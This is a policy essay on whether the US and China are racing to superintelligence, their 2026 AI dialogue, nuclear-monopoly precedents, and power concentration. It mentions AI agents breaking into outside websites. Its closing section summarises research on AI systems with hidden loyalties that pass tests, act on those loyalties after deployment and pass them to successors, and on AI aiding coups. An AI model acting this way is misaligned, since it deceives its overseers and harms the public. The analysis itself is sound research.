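Evidence that each round of AI-driven research was producing larger gains than the last would strengthen the case considerably, especially if the gap with China widened at the same time. The leader would also have to show that skilled state hackers couldn't steal its models. To turn its lead into control, it would need to track nearly all of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, despite decoys and before the rival could change its defences. A larger lead in test scores wouldn't establish any of these conditions, and an early bid makes most sense if all of them are likely.

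A bid for dominance would not end the race if China's nuclear weapons could survive anything the leader built, however long its lead, or if spies could copy each new model within weeks. If progress stays steady and Chinese developers remain about seven months behind, the United States will have an ordinary technological advantage that allows some extra caution.

The evidence from 2026 is closest to this last case. That could change quickly, since researchers might find a much stronger feedback loop within months. But submarines, sensors and missile defences take years to build, so a government could suddenly be far ahead in AI and still have no safe way to make a nuclear rival stop.

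## Whether the United States and China are racing

Whether an American bid for primacy would respond to a race or start one depends on what China would do without it. As an illustration, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that China will race in any case, and a further 40 percent chance that it will race only in response to an American project. The bid would then raise the chance of a Chinese race from 20 to 60 percent. Evidence that China is interested in superintelligence is therefore not enough to show whether it would race without an American bid, because that interest may depend on what the United States does.

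### What the United States says and does

The clearest official call for a race came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The commission advises Congress and has no power to start such a programme itself.

The White House published its own plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. It describes a race for global dominance in AI and compares it to the space race, but the goal is mostly industrial. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI industry and user base will set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military strength. The plan therefore concentrates on cutting regulation, building data centres and power supplies faster, and selling American AI to allies. It also recommends research on understanding and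 controlling AI systems. A government could carry out nearly all of the plan without wanting a superintelligence.

President Trump's statements are harder to interpret. In September 2026 he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China. By 20 November this had become "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). His administration had renamed AI "superintelligence" in the meantime, so he probably meant the same thing as before. But he now regularly tells Chinese officials that he intends to win at superintelligence, and they can't be sure that only the word has changed.

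The Trump administration's conduct doesn't fit a race for a decisive lead very well. A government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would be unlikely to sell its rival H200 chips or ask its own companies to hold back their best models. But in November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Trump also said that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and that he could accept selling no chips to China, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

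The companies come much closer to racing in the strict sense. The Los Angeles Times describes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as trying to build AGI first. The American government encourages these private efforts and sometimes slows them down, but doesn't run them. That may not reassure China, because the American government would presumably be able to use a superintelligence built by one of these companies.

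### What China says and does

Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI than on building the most powerful system. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" guideline, which aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could meet these targets, which cover factories, hospitals and consumers, with models some way behind the best. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe there are "multiple races", and that theirs is to spread AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy.

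The available figures on Chinese spending also suggest that the government cares more about ending its dependence on foreign suppliers than about winning a race to build superintelligence. A national AI investment fund that the government set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The third round of its semiconductor fund, from 2024, had 344 billion yuan, nearly six times as much. However, the two funds are only part of what China spends, and chips are also what a superintelligence project would need most.

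China's response to the H200 is better evidence, because it involves a sacrifice. American officials allowed the sales, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders while it tried to develop its own chips. He thought those were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that thought the next two or three years would decide who ruled the world would want every good chip it could get. China seems to have accepted slower progress so that it can eventually stop depending on American chips. It might also have feared that the United States would cut off the supply once Chinese developers relied on it, but a government with that fear is also preparing for a long competition.

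In diplomacy, China presents itself as the advocate of shared rules. Three days after the White House published "Winning the Race", Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at a conference in Shanghai, and China released an action plan on global AI governance that called for wider access to the technology as well as safety. China gives up little by making these proposals. As the country in second place, it benefits from rules that bind the leader and from anything that spreads the leader's technology, so it would have reason to make them whether or not it secretly hoped to win.

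### The argument that Americans made the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a race to superintelligence comes mostly from American actors. He accepts that the United States and China compete over AI, but does not consider this evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. He warns that the fiction could become true if people act on it.

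Companies have good reasons to repeat the claim that the United States and China are racing. *When the Chips Are Down*, which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in April 2026, describes technology companies as power brokers that lobby governments over how to conduct the rivalry. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) points out that OpenAI, when arguing for infrastructure and favourable policies, has called AI a race that the United States "can and must win". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

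Supporters of selling advanced chips to China and opponents such as Amodei both say their policy would keep the United States ahead. Because people can use the idea of a race to defend whichever policy they already favor, its popularity is poor evidence that the two countries are racing.

But OpenAI's motives are poor evidence that China isn't racing, because OpenAI would profit from alarm about China either way. The same caution applies to *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an essay by Edemilson Paraná in a Chinese state magazine. Paraná argues that American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, and that Chinese progress then convinces Washington to restrict and accelerate further. This is a plausible account of a security dilemma, and China's reluctance to buy H200s fits it. Beijing would also like Americans to believe it, because it is an argument for fewer restrictions.

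Not all influential Americans say the United States and China are racing, either. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay saying he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

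### Signs that China might race

Some Chinese companies say they want superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described a three-stage path to it in September 2025. In the first stage AI learns from humans, in the second it acts on their behalf, and in the third it improves itself and surpasses them. Wu said AGI was certain and only the beginning. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) to cloud computing and AI over three years, and he said it would spend more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also named AGI as his company's goal.

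This weakens the claim that only the United States is racing. If Zuckerberg's statements count as evidence about the United States, then Wu's must count as evidence about China. But Wu was speaking at a conference for Alibaba's cloud customers, and an executive who sells computing has reason to predict high demand for it. Alibaba's plan shows that a large Chinese company is prepared to aim for superintelligence, but not that the Chinese state has adopted that goal.

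A more serious objection is that China might be holding back only because it has no choice. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that China's position behind the United States was not a deliberate strategy. Leaders of top Chinese laboratories complain that they lack computing power, and some have said they may never catch up. Many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair" by Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. Their despair suggests that they do want to keep up with the frontier. Chinese companies are also short of money. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, compared OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market.

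Sheehan says people in Washington are so convinced of AGI's importance that they can't believe China isn't pursuing it, and wonder whether its talk of applications conceals a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Nobody can rule out a secret project, but one large enough to overtake the American companies would need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips, leaving noticeably fewer for its commercial developers. And if open investment in AI is taken as evidence that China is racing, and the absence of an open project as evidence that it is racing in secret, nothing China does could count as restraint.

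Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese leaders are less convinced than Americans that AGI will change everything. His view is compatible with Remler's, since China's engineers may long to reach the frontier while its leaders spend the available chips on industry. How the state uses additional computing power helps show whether it lacks the means to race or the desire. The Los Angeles Times reports that so far it has directed computing towards specific applications rather than more powerful general models, which suggests a lack of desire, as do the few H200 orders. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That could change, because China has companies that want to race and a government that could quickly give them more help. A visible American project, or another shock like Mythos, could persuade the government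 to do so.

### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan later said that China sees any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. That suspicion would have been natural, since the United States wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while restricting China's ability to build it.

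That November, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" and advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but the team showed little interest.

Mythos made American officials more open to talking with China about AI, and before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 they were exploring an emergency channel. But there was still almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks on governing AI, according to Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The May summit led to a joint Board of Trade, but the AI channel had to wait until the presidents met again in September.

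Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first round of the new dialogue that month, during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue, with another meeting by November, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments announced the agreement in similar terms, except that the White House called the subject "super intelligence".

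The channel is meant for incidents like those in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents had entered a Chinese power grid, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it wasn't an attack.

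The September announcement did not specify which incidents the United States and China would report to each other, or what they would disclose (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

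### What November produced

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new restrictions on chips and remote access followed six days later. The Commerce Department issued them, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. So while Bessent was leading the dialogue with China, his department was tightening the controls that had derailed the Geneva talks. Beijing objected, but the summit went ahead.

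Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. This covers much more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. No written statement from the summit included the agreement, and neither "major" nor "involved" has a stated definition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who has ten seconds to approve such a recommendation has little control over the decision, even though a human is involved.

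The Chinese account was more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, with no mention of military operations. Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super", but gave no details or timetable. That same week he had told the APEC summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

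None of this came from the dialogue itself. The governments had set its next round for 27 November, according to Taiwan's *United Daily News*. Reports up to 24 November describe the round as still to come, so they don't show whether it took place or what it produced. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had set out an agenda in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would work on a common definition of a major risk, and on rules for which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. China also wanted more countries to take part in discussions of AI. In Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks next consider what developers must do before they release a system.

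### How much trust this record supports

None of these agreements has required either country to give up a model, a chip or a training run. Each government already has strong reasons to keep machines from starting a nuclear war, so promising to do so is little evidence of whether it would keep a promise that meant giving up the lead in AI. The two governments haven't started negotiating about holding back from building superintelligence, where trust would matter most.

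Each side also has specific suspicions, which it can support with history. China sees safety talks as another way to hold it back. American officials believe that in negotiations over China's entry to the World Trade Organization and over cybersecurity, Beijing argued that it was behind and won concessions that hurt American companies. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while the United States keeps its advantage. Bessent has said much the same in public. China can accept that arrangement for an incident channel, which works equally well for the country that is behind, but it would be much less likely to accept limits on training, which could preserve the American lead.

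Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can currently agree on. He may be underestimating how quickly fear can lead governments to cooperate. In 2024 the Chinese delegation treated loss of control as a theoretical problem, and in early 2025 the Trump administration wasn't interested in talking. Within two years both had agreed to a channel for reporting loss of control, because a frightening model and several escapes had given them a common problem. They trusted each other no more than before, and the export controls were still in place.

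The channel could also give each country better evidence of whether the other can be trusted than any summit has. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing reported it promptly, American intelligence agencies could check the report against their own information, and China could do the same with American reports. Each honest report of an embarrassing failure would make the next one easier to believe. But this would work only if both governments made their companies disclose such failures at home and neither used the other's admissions to argue for new sanctions.

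## The American atomic monopoly and other precedents

The United States and China are negotiating about AI as near equals. The closest precedent for one country's early dominance is the American atomic monopoly, which lasted from the first US atomic test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Americans at the time proposed most of the things a country might do with such a lead. Some wanted to give up the monopoly in exchange for international control, others wanted to use it for diplomatic pressure, and a few wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up.

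### An offer to give up the bomb

In early 1946 the State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They first considered a treaty banning atomic weapons, with inspectors to enforce it, and concluded unanimously that this offered "no prospect of security". Nuclear power and bomb-making use largely the same materials and plants, so inspectors would need to know as much as the operators did. One type of uranium plant alone would need about 300 inspectors. Talented scientists wouldn't want such dreary work, and each country's fear that others were cheating would give it a reason to cheat too.

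The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Inspection would be much easier, because any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its purpose. This relied on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would see it happen and have plants of their own. The result would have been a single security order in which no nation had primacy. Some proposals for an international AI project follow the same design.

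The plan let countries run power stations on "denatured" uranium, which the consultants thought nobody could use in a bomb. No such material exists, so even a successful agreement would have had a serious gap. Better algorithms could open a similar gap in a treaty that limits the size of AI training runs.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, and barred the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect a violator. Baruch warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

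Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first. Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that week, lists his terms: states would destroy their atomic weapons within three months and pass laws against violations within six.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | International authority owns the uranium and runs the plants | Authority controls dangerous plants, and licenses or inspects the rest | States continue it but may not build weapons |
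| American bombs | United States gives them up in a late stage | United States gives them up once controls work | United States destroys them within three months |
| Violations | Early warning lets other states respond | Swift punishment without a veto | National penalties, and Security Council sanctions subject to the veto |

Gromyko agreed with the American consultants that inspection could not guarantee security, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. The consultants wanted to give an international body more power, but he said the only guarantee was cooperation among nations.

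### Why the talks failed

The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946 (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and according to OSTI's *International Control*, it was "a dead letter" by early 1947. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) concludes that the American administration had lost hope by mid-1946, and that the American and Soviet governments negotiated mainly for propaganda after that. Neither government slowed its bomb programme during the talks.

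The order of the steps was a fundamental problem. Baruch wanted a survey of uranium resources near the beginning and American disarmament near the end. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the United States did not know how much uranium the Soviets had or how far their research had progressed. Baruch was asking the Soviets to give up both before the United States decided whether to proceed. The information would also have revealed targets for American bombers.

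Suppose the Soviet Union would gain *B* from a completed agreement, lose *L* if the United States withdrew after the survey, and gain *A* by refusing the deal and building its own bomb. It should accept only if it thought the probability that the United States would complete the agreement was above (*A* + *L*)/(*B* + *L*). With invented values of 1 for *B*, 3 for *L* and 0.5 for *A*, that threshold is 87.5 percent. If smaller, more balanced steps reduced *L* to 1, the threshold would fall to 75 percent.

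Gromyko's plan shifted the problem to the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs before it could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't secretly building any. Even if disarmament had proceeded in small steps, the United States would eventually have had to give up its last bomb.

Baruch focused instead on the veto, which probably mattered much less. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann objected that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whether or not the Security Council approved.

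Any plan for international control would probably have failed. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept one, because he was determined to have his own bomb and opposed foreign inspection. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. American support was also weak. Many officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe believe an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military equality between the two powers, which would have made a balanced bargain easier to find.

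This is an unfavourable precedent for Aschenbrenner's plan to get ahead first and then offer China a deal. The United States had already won the race to the bomb when it offered to share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union still refused. Aschenbrenner's supporters could reply that the Soviet Union refused because it expected to have its own bomb soon (*A* was high), and that a decisive lead in AI would leave China without that alternative. If so, the lead would have to be much greater than the American lead in 1946.

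### What the monopoly secured

The United States kept the size of its arsenal secret, and it was surprisingly small:

| Year | American bombs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Japan surrenders |
| 1946 | 9 | Talks on international control |
| 1947 | 13 | Baruch Plan is effectively dead |
| 1948 | 50 | Soviet blockade of Berlin begins |
| 1949 | More than 100 | Blockade ends; first Soviet test |

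Zaidi and Dafoe, who give the figures from 1947 onwards, add that the American armed forces had trouble assembling and delivering even these few bombs. In May 1949 a committee of officers under the air force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have occupied much of western Europe. The monopoly on the bomb did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

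Some American leaders hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to negotiate with. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, shared that hope at first, but turned to international control in late 1945 after he found that the bomb wasn't helping him negotiate. The Soviet Union then consolidated its control of eastern Europe. In June 1948 it cut off road, rail and water access to the western-held parts of Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but it broke the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

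Fear of the bomb may still have been one reason Soviet forces didn't shoot down the transport planes or invade western Europe. But Stalin was also wary of another major war so soon after the last one, so it is hard to say how much the bomb contributed. If it did deter an invasion, it helped the United States protect what it already had. A country leading in AI that wants to stop all dangerous AI development would have to compel a rival to give something up, and the bomb was of little use for that.

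### Bertrand Russell and preventive war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wanted the United States to use its monopoly while it lasted. According to an audience member at one of his speeches, he argued that the United States should attack first because the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, history showed that two such powers would eventually fight, and their war would be far more destructive than either world war. Scholars dispute whether Russell wanted an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on David Blitz's work, write that he wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot suggested an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities.

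Russell's argument depends on how likely the later war was. If the later war would be ten times as bad as a war in the 1940s, and an early war would reliably prevent it, attacking is the lesser evil whenever the chance of the later war is above 10 percent. Russell seems to have thought that chance was close to 100 percent. The war has not happened, but that doesn't prove the chance was below 10 percent. According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis alone at between one in three and even.

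The weaker assumption is that attacking would have worked. The United States had few bombs and a demobilised army, and its planners didn't know where many of the Soviet facilities were. Even if it had destroyed them all, the Soviet Union could have rebuilt them unless someone occupied the country or kept bombing it. The same weaknesses would have undermined an ultimatum, because Stalin could see that the United States was poorly prepared to carry it out. By rough estimates, a general war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands of people in allied countries, if not more.

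There were also political obstacles to an attack. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, and many officials thought a surprise attack would violate American principles. Others expected alliances and economic aid to contain the Soviet Union without a war. Overconfidence about the American lead may also have mattered, since a government that expects to keep its monopoly for years has little reason to fight for it now. Zaidi and Dafoe think an attack would have been a realistic option if American leaders had known how quickly the Soviet programme was advancing and where its facilities were.

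Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. At least one historical case goes against this finding, because the United States did not attack to preserve its atomic monopoly in the 1940s. But its restraint came partly from ignorance and weakness, and a leader in superintelligence might be neither ignorant nor weak.

### How long Americans thought it would last

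Some of the best-informed people predicted the length of the monopoly well. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years and one month after the first American test. Barnard and colleagues made a vaguer prediction that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

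The military was much further off. One of its war plans assumed the monopoly would most probably last until 1956. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for such a bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable.

General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, explained his confidence in 1948 by comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. He also believed that the Soviet Union had too little high-grade uranium and couldn't quickly learn to use poorer ore. He underestimated how much a determined government could achieve by concentrating its resources. By one historian's estimate, the Soviet programme cost more than the American one. Soviet scientists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, and spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a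 physicist on the Manhattan Project, helped them. The official American history of the project, which Groves had approved for publication, was also useful to them, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

The United States responded to the Soviet test by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952. Zaidi and Dafoe date the Soviet equivalent to November 1955. The second American lead was therefore about a year shorter than the first, and when it ended both countries had far more destructive weapons.

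### Races against rivals that were behind

Americans underestimated the Soviet bomb programme, but they had earlier overestimated the German one. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and scientists who had fled Hitler feared that he would get an atomic bomb first. Their fear was reasonable, and it helped persuade the United States to start the Manhattan Project, which cost about $30 billion in today's money. But in late 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

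The Manhattan Project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined only because of the German threat, left when he learned that there was no such threat, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, whose own programme had also made little progress. By then the project had its own momentum and the government had found other uses for the bomb. The attacks on Japan led Stalin to speed up the Soviet programme, so the American race against Germany, which was barely competing, helped to start a real race with the Soviet Union.

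The missile gap of the late 1950s was a similar mistake. In 1958 American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. Even after satellite photographs disproved this claim, his administration planned a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union was now clearly behind, and in 1962 it secretly placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference. This led to the Cuban missile crisis, which Kennedy thought might well end in nuclear war.

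In both cases the programme continued after the fear that justified it had passed. By the time better intelligence arrived, armed forces, companies and politicians had their own reasons to keep it going. Anyone who wants to race China to superintelligence as a precaution, and to stop if China turns out not to be racing, should expect the same difficulty.

### Keeping allies out of the race

The best historical evidence for primacy comes from American relations with allies. In 1963 Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, and the United States is one of the main reasons there are so few. West Germany promised in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons on its territory, as part of the arrangements for joining NATO, the American-led military alliance. Japan could have built a bomb but has relied on American protection instead.

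The United States also used pressure when protection wasn't enough. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. American officials warned that the whole relationship was at risk, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium. Taiwan agreed to similar demands in the 1970s but continued some of its weapons work. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist revealed the programme to the Americans, who made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

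These countries depended on the United States for their security, so the Americans could offer protection worth more than a small nuclear arsenal and threaten to withdraw it. They were less successful with less dependent allies. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, and France tested one in 1960 because its leaders doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to save Paris. Israel and Pakistan also acquired nuclear weapons despite American objections.

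The United States had Soviet help in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union restrained its allies and helped negotiate the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire the bomb. But Soviet influence had limits too. When the Soviet Union stopped helping China's nuclear programme in 1959, China continued without it and tested a bomb five years later. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) argues that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the authority Baruch proposed, which was never created.

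A leading country could use the same methods to reduce the number of states racing to superintelligence. That would help somewhat, because in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, fewer competitors usually means less danger. But American guarantees worked on countries that feared a country other than the United States. China would be racing because it feared the United States, so an American promise of protection would mean little to it.

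Allies might also want more in return than they did for giving up the bomb. Japan could become rich without nuclear weapons, but a country that gave up advanced AI might fall behind in medicine, industry and many other fields. The leading country would therefore have to share the benefits of its AI on terms its allies trusted, as Amodei's coalition would.

### How far the analogy holds

Katzke and Futerman explain that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive only if the technology changed the balance of power suddenly, as the first atomic bomb did. The argument for racing depends on this similarity, so its supporters can't reject the nuclear precedent altogether, although superintelligence would differ from the bomb in several other ways.

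An atomic bomb doesn't act on its own, so the United States could keep its monopoly for four years without any danger that the weapon would escape human control. The American monopoly therefore provides no evidence that a country could safely hold a monopoly on superintelligence.

Atomic bombs also did not help scientists design better bombs, so the American lead shrank as the Soviet Union repeated work that others had already done. AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead grow. If that feedback became strong, the four years of the American atomic monopoly would be a poor guide to how long an AI monopoly would last, and the leader might turn its lead into military power much faster than the United States did after 1945.

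Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, more weapons add little to its security, so the Soviet Union could become reasonably safe while it was still behind. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A country that trailed in AI might never feel that it had enough, which makes it harder for rivals to reach a stable balance.

Atomic programmes were easier to monitor than AI projects are. They needed uranium, enormous factories and eventually a test, which other countries could detect from radioactive debris. A frontier AI project needs large data centres, but satellites can't show what is running inside them, and testing a model doesn't require an explosion that other countries could detect. Americans misjudged the German and Soviet bomb programmes and the missile gap even though the evidence was physical. However, the United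 States knows much more about China's economy and science than it knew about those of Stalin's Soviet Union, and Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to examine.

Unlike the first atomic bombs, the leading AI models belong to private companies, which sell access to them around the world. The American government owned its bombs and the factories that made them, so it could offer to transfer them to an international authority. A government that wanted to trade away its lead in AI would first have to take control from its own companies, or impose limits that the companies might fight in Congress and the courts. It would also be restricting a technology that already earns a great deal of money, whereas nobody was selling atomic power in 1946.

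Finally, everyone negotiating in 1946 knew what had happened to Hiroshima. No AI accident has come close to that, and losing control of AI is harder to picture than a destroyed city, so support for international control of AI may be weaker. But even after Hiroshima, the negotiators did not reach an agreement, and a single case from the aftermath of a world war can't show how likely an agreement is under other conditions.

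The problem of who concedes first would arise with AI as it did with the bomb. The leader would want to give up its advantage last, and its rival would fear revealing its secrets to a country that might then withdraw from the agreement. The danger of misjudging a rival is probably greater for AI, because the decisive evidence could be a model that only a few people in one company have seen.

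## Power concentration and abuse inside the leading state

The American atomic monopoly did little to change who held power inside the United States. President Truman had to win an election in 1948, while the monopoly lasted, and in 1953 he handed a much larger arsenal to a president from the other party. Truman still depended on people to govern, because a bomb can't arrest opponents or run a ministry, as superintelligence might. If a state used superintelligence to overcome every foreign rival, a few people who captured that state would have nobody left to stop them.

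### Why rulers need other people

A president who wants to close a legislature by force needs soldiers willing to do it and officials willing to keep the government running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. In August 1991, hardliners trying to take over the Soviet Union sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his army against protesters, but the army went in under other commanders.

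Workers have a slower kind of influence, because governments depend on their taxes and are harmed by strikes. If AI did most of the work, a government that controlled the data centres could stay rich while ignoring the public.

AI would also change the odds that a coup fails because enough people refuse to take part. If a coup needs ten military units, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of obeying, all ten will obey only about 11 percent of the time. If ten copies of one AI model replaced them, the copies would probably all make the same decision, so the chance that all ten obey would be close to 80 percent. But if the model reliably refused such orders, all ten copies would refuse and the coup would fail. The risk therefore depends heavily on how developers train the model and who can retrain it.

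The plotters would need to automate only enough of the army to manage without the people most likely to refuse orders. But soldiers and officials who can stop a president can also help to stop a misaligned AI, so a ruler who had dismissed them would have little protection if the AI turned out to have goals of its own.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three risk factors in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

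One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a single person. A head of state could insist that AI soldiers and officials follow his orders even when they conflict with the law, and could present this as ordinary military discipline. People might not object until he gave his first illegal order, and by then it would be too late.

An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, seeming to serve the army or the public while serving someone else, such as an executive of the company that made it. It could behave perfectly in tests and act on its loyalty only once it was in wide use. If it helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

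Finally, a small group could keep the strongest systems for itself. It would then have the equivalent of a huge staff of experts in strategy, hacking and weapons design, while its opponents had older models or none. This could happen inside a company or a government agency before any army relied on AI. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar danger when they warn that racing could end democracy at home.

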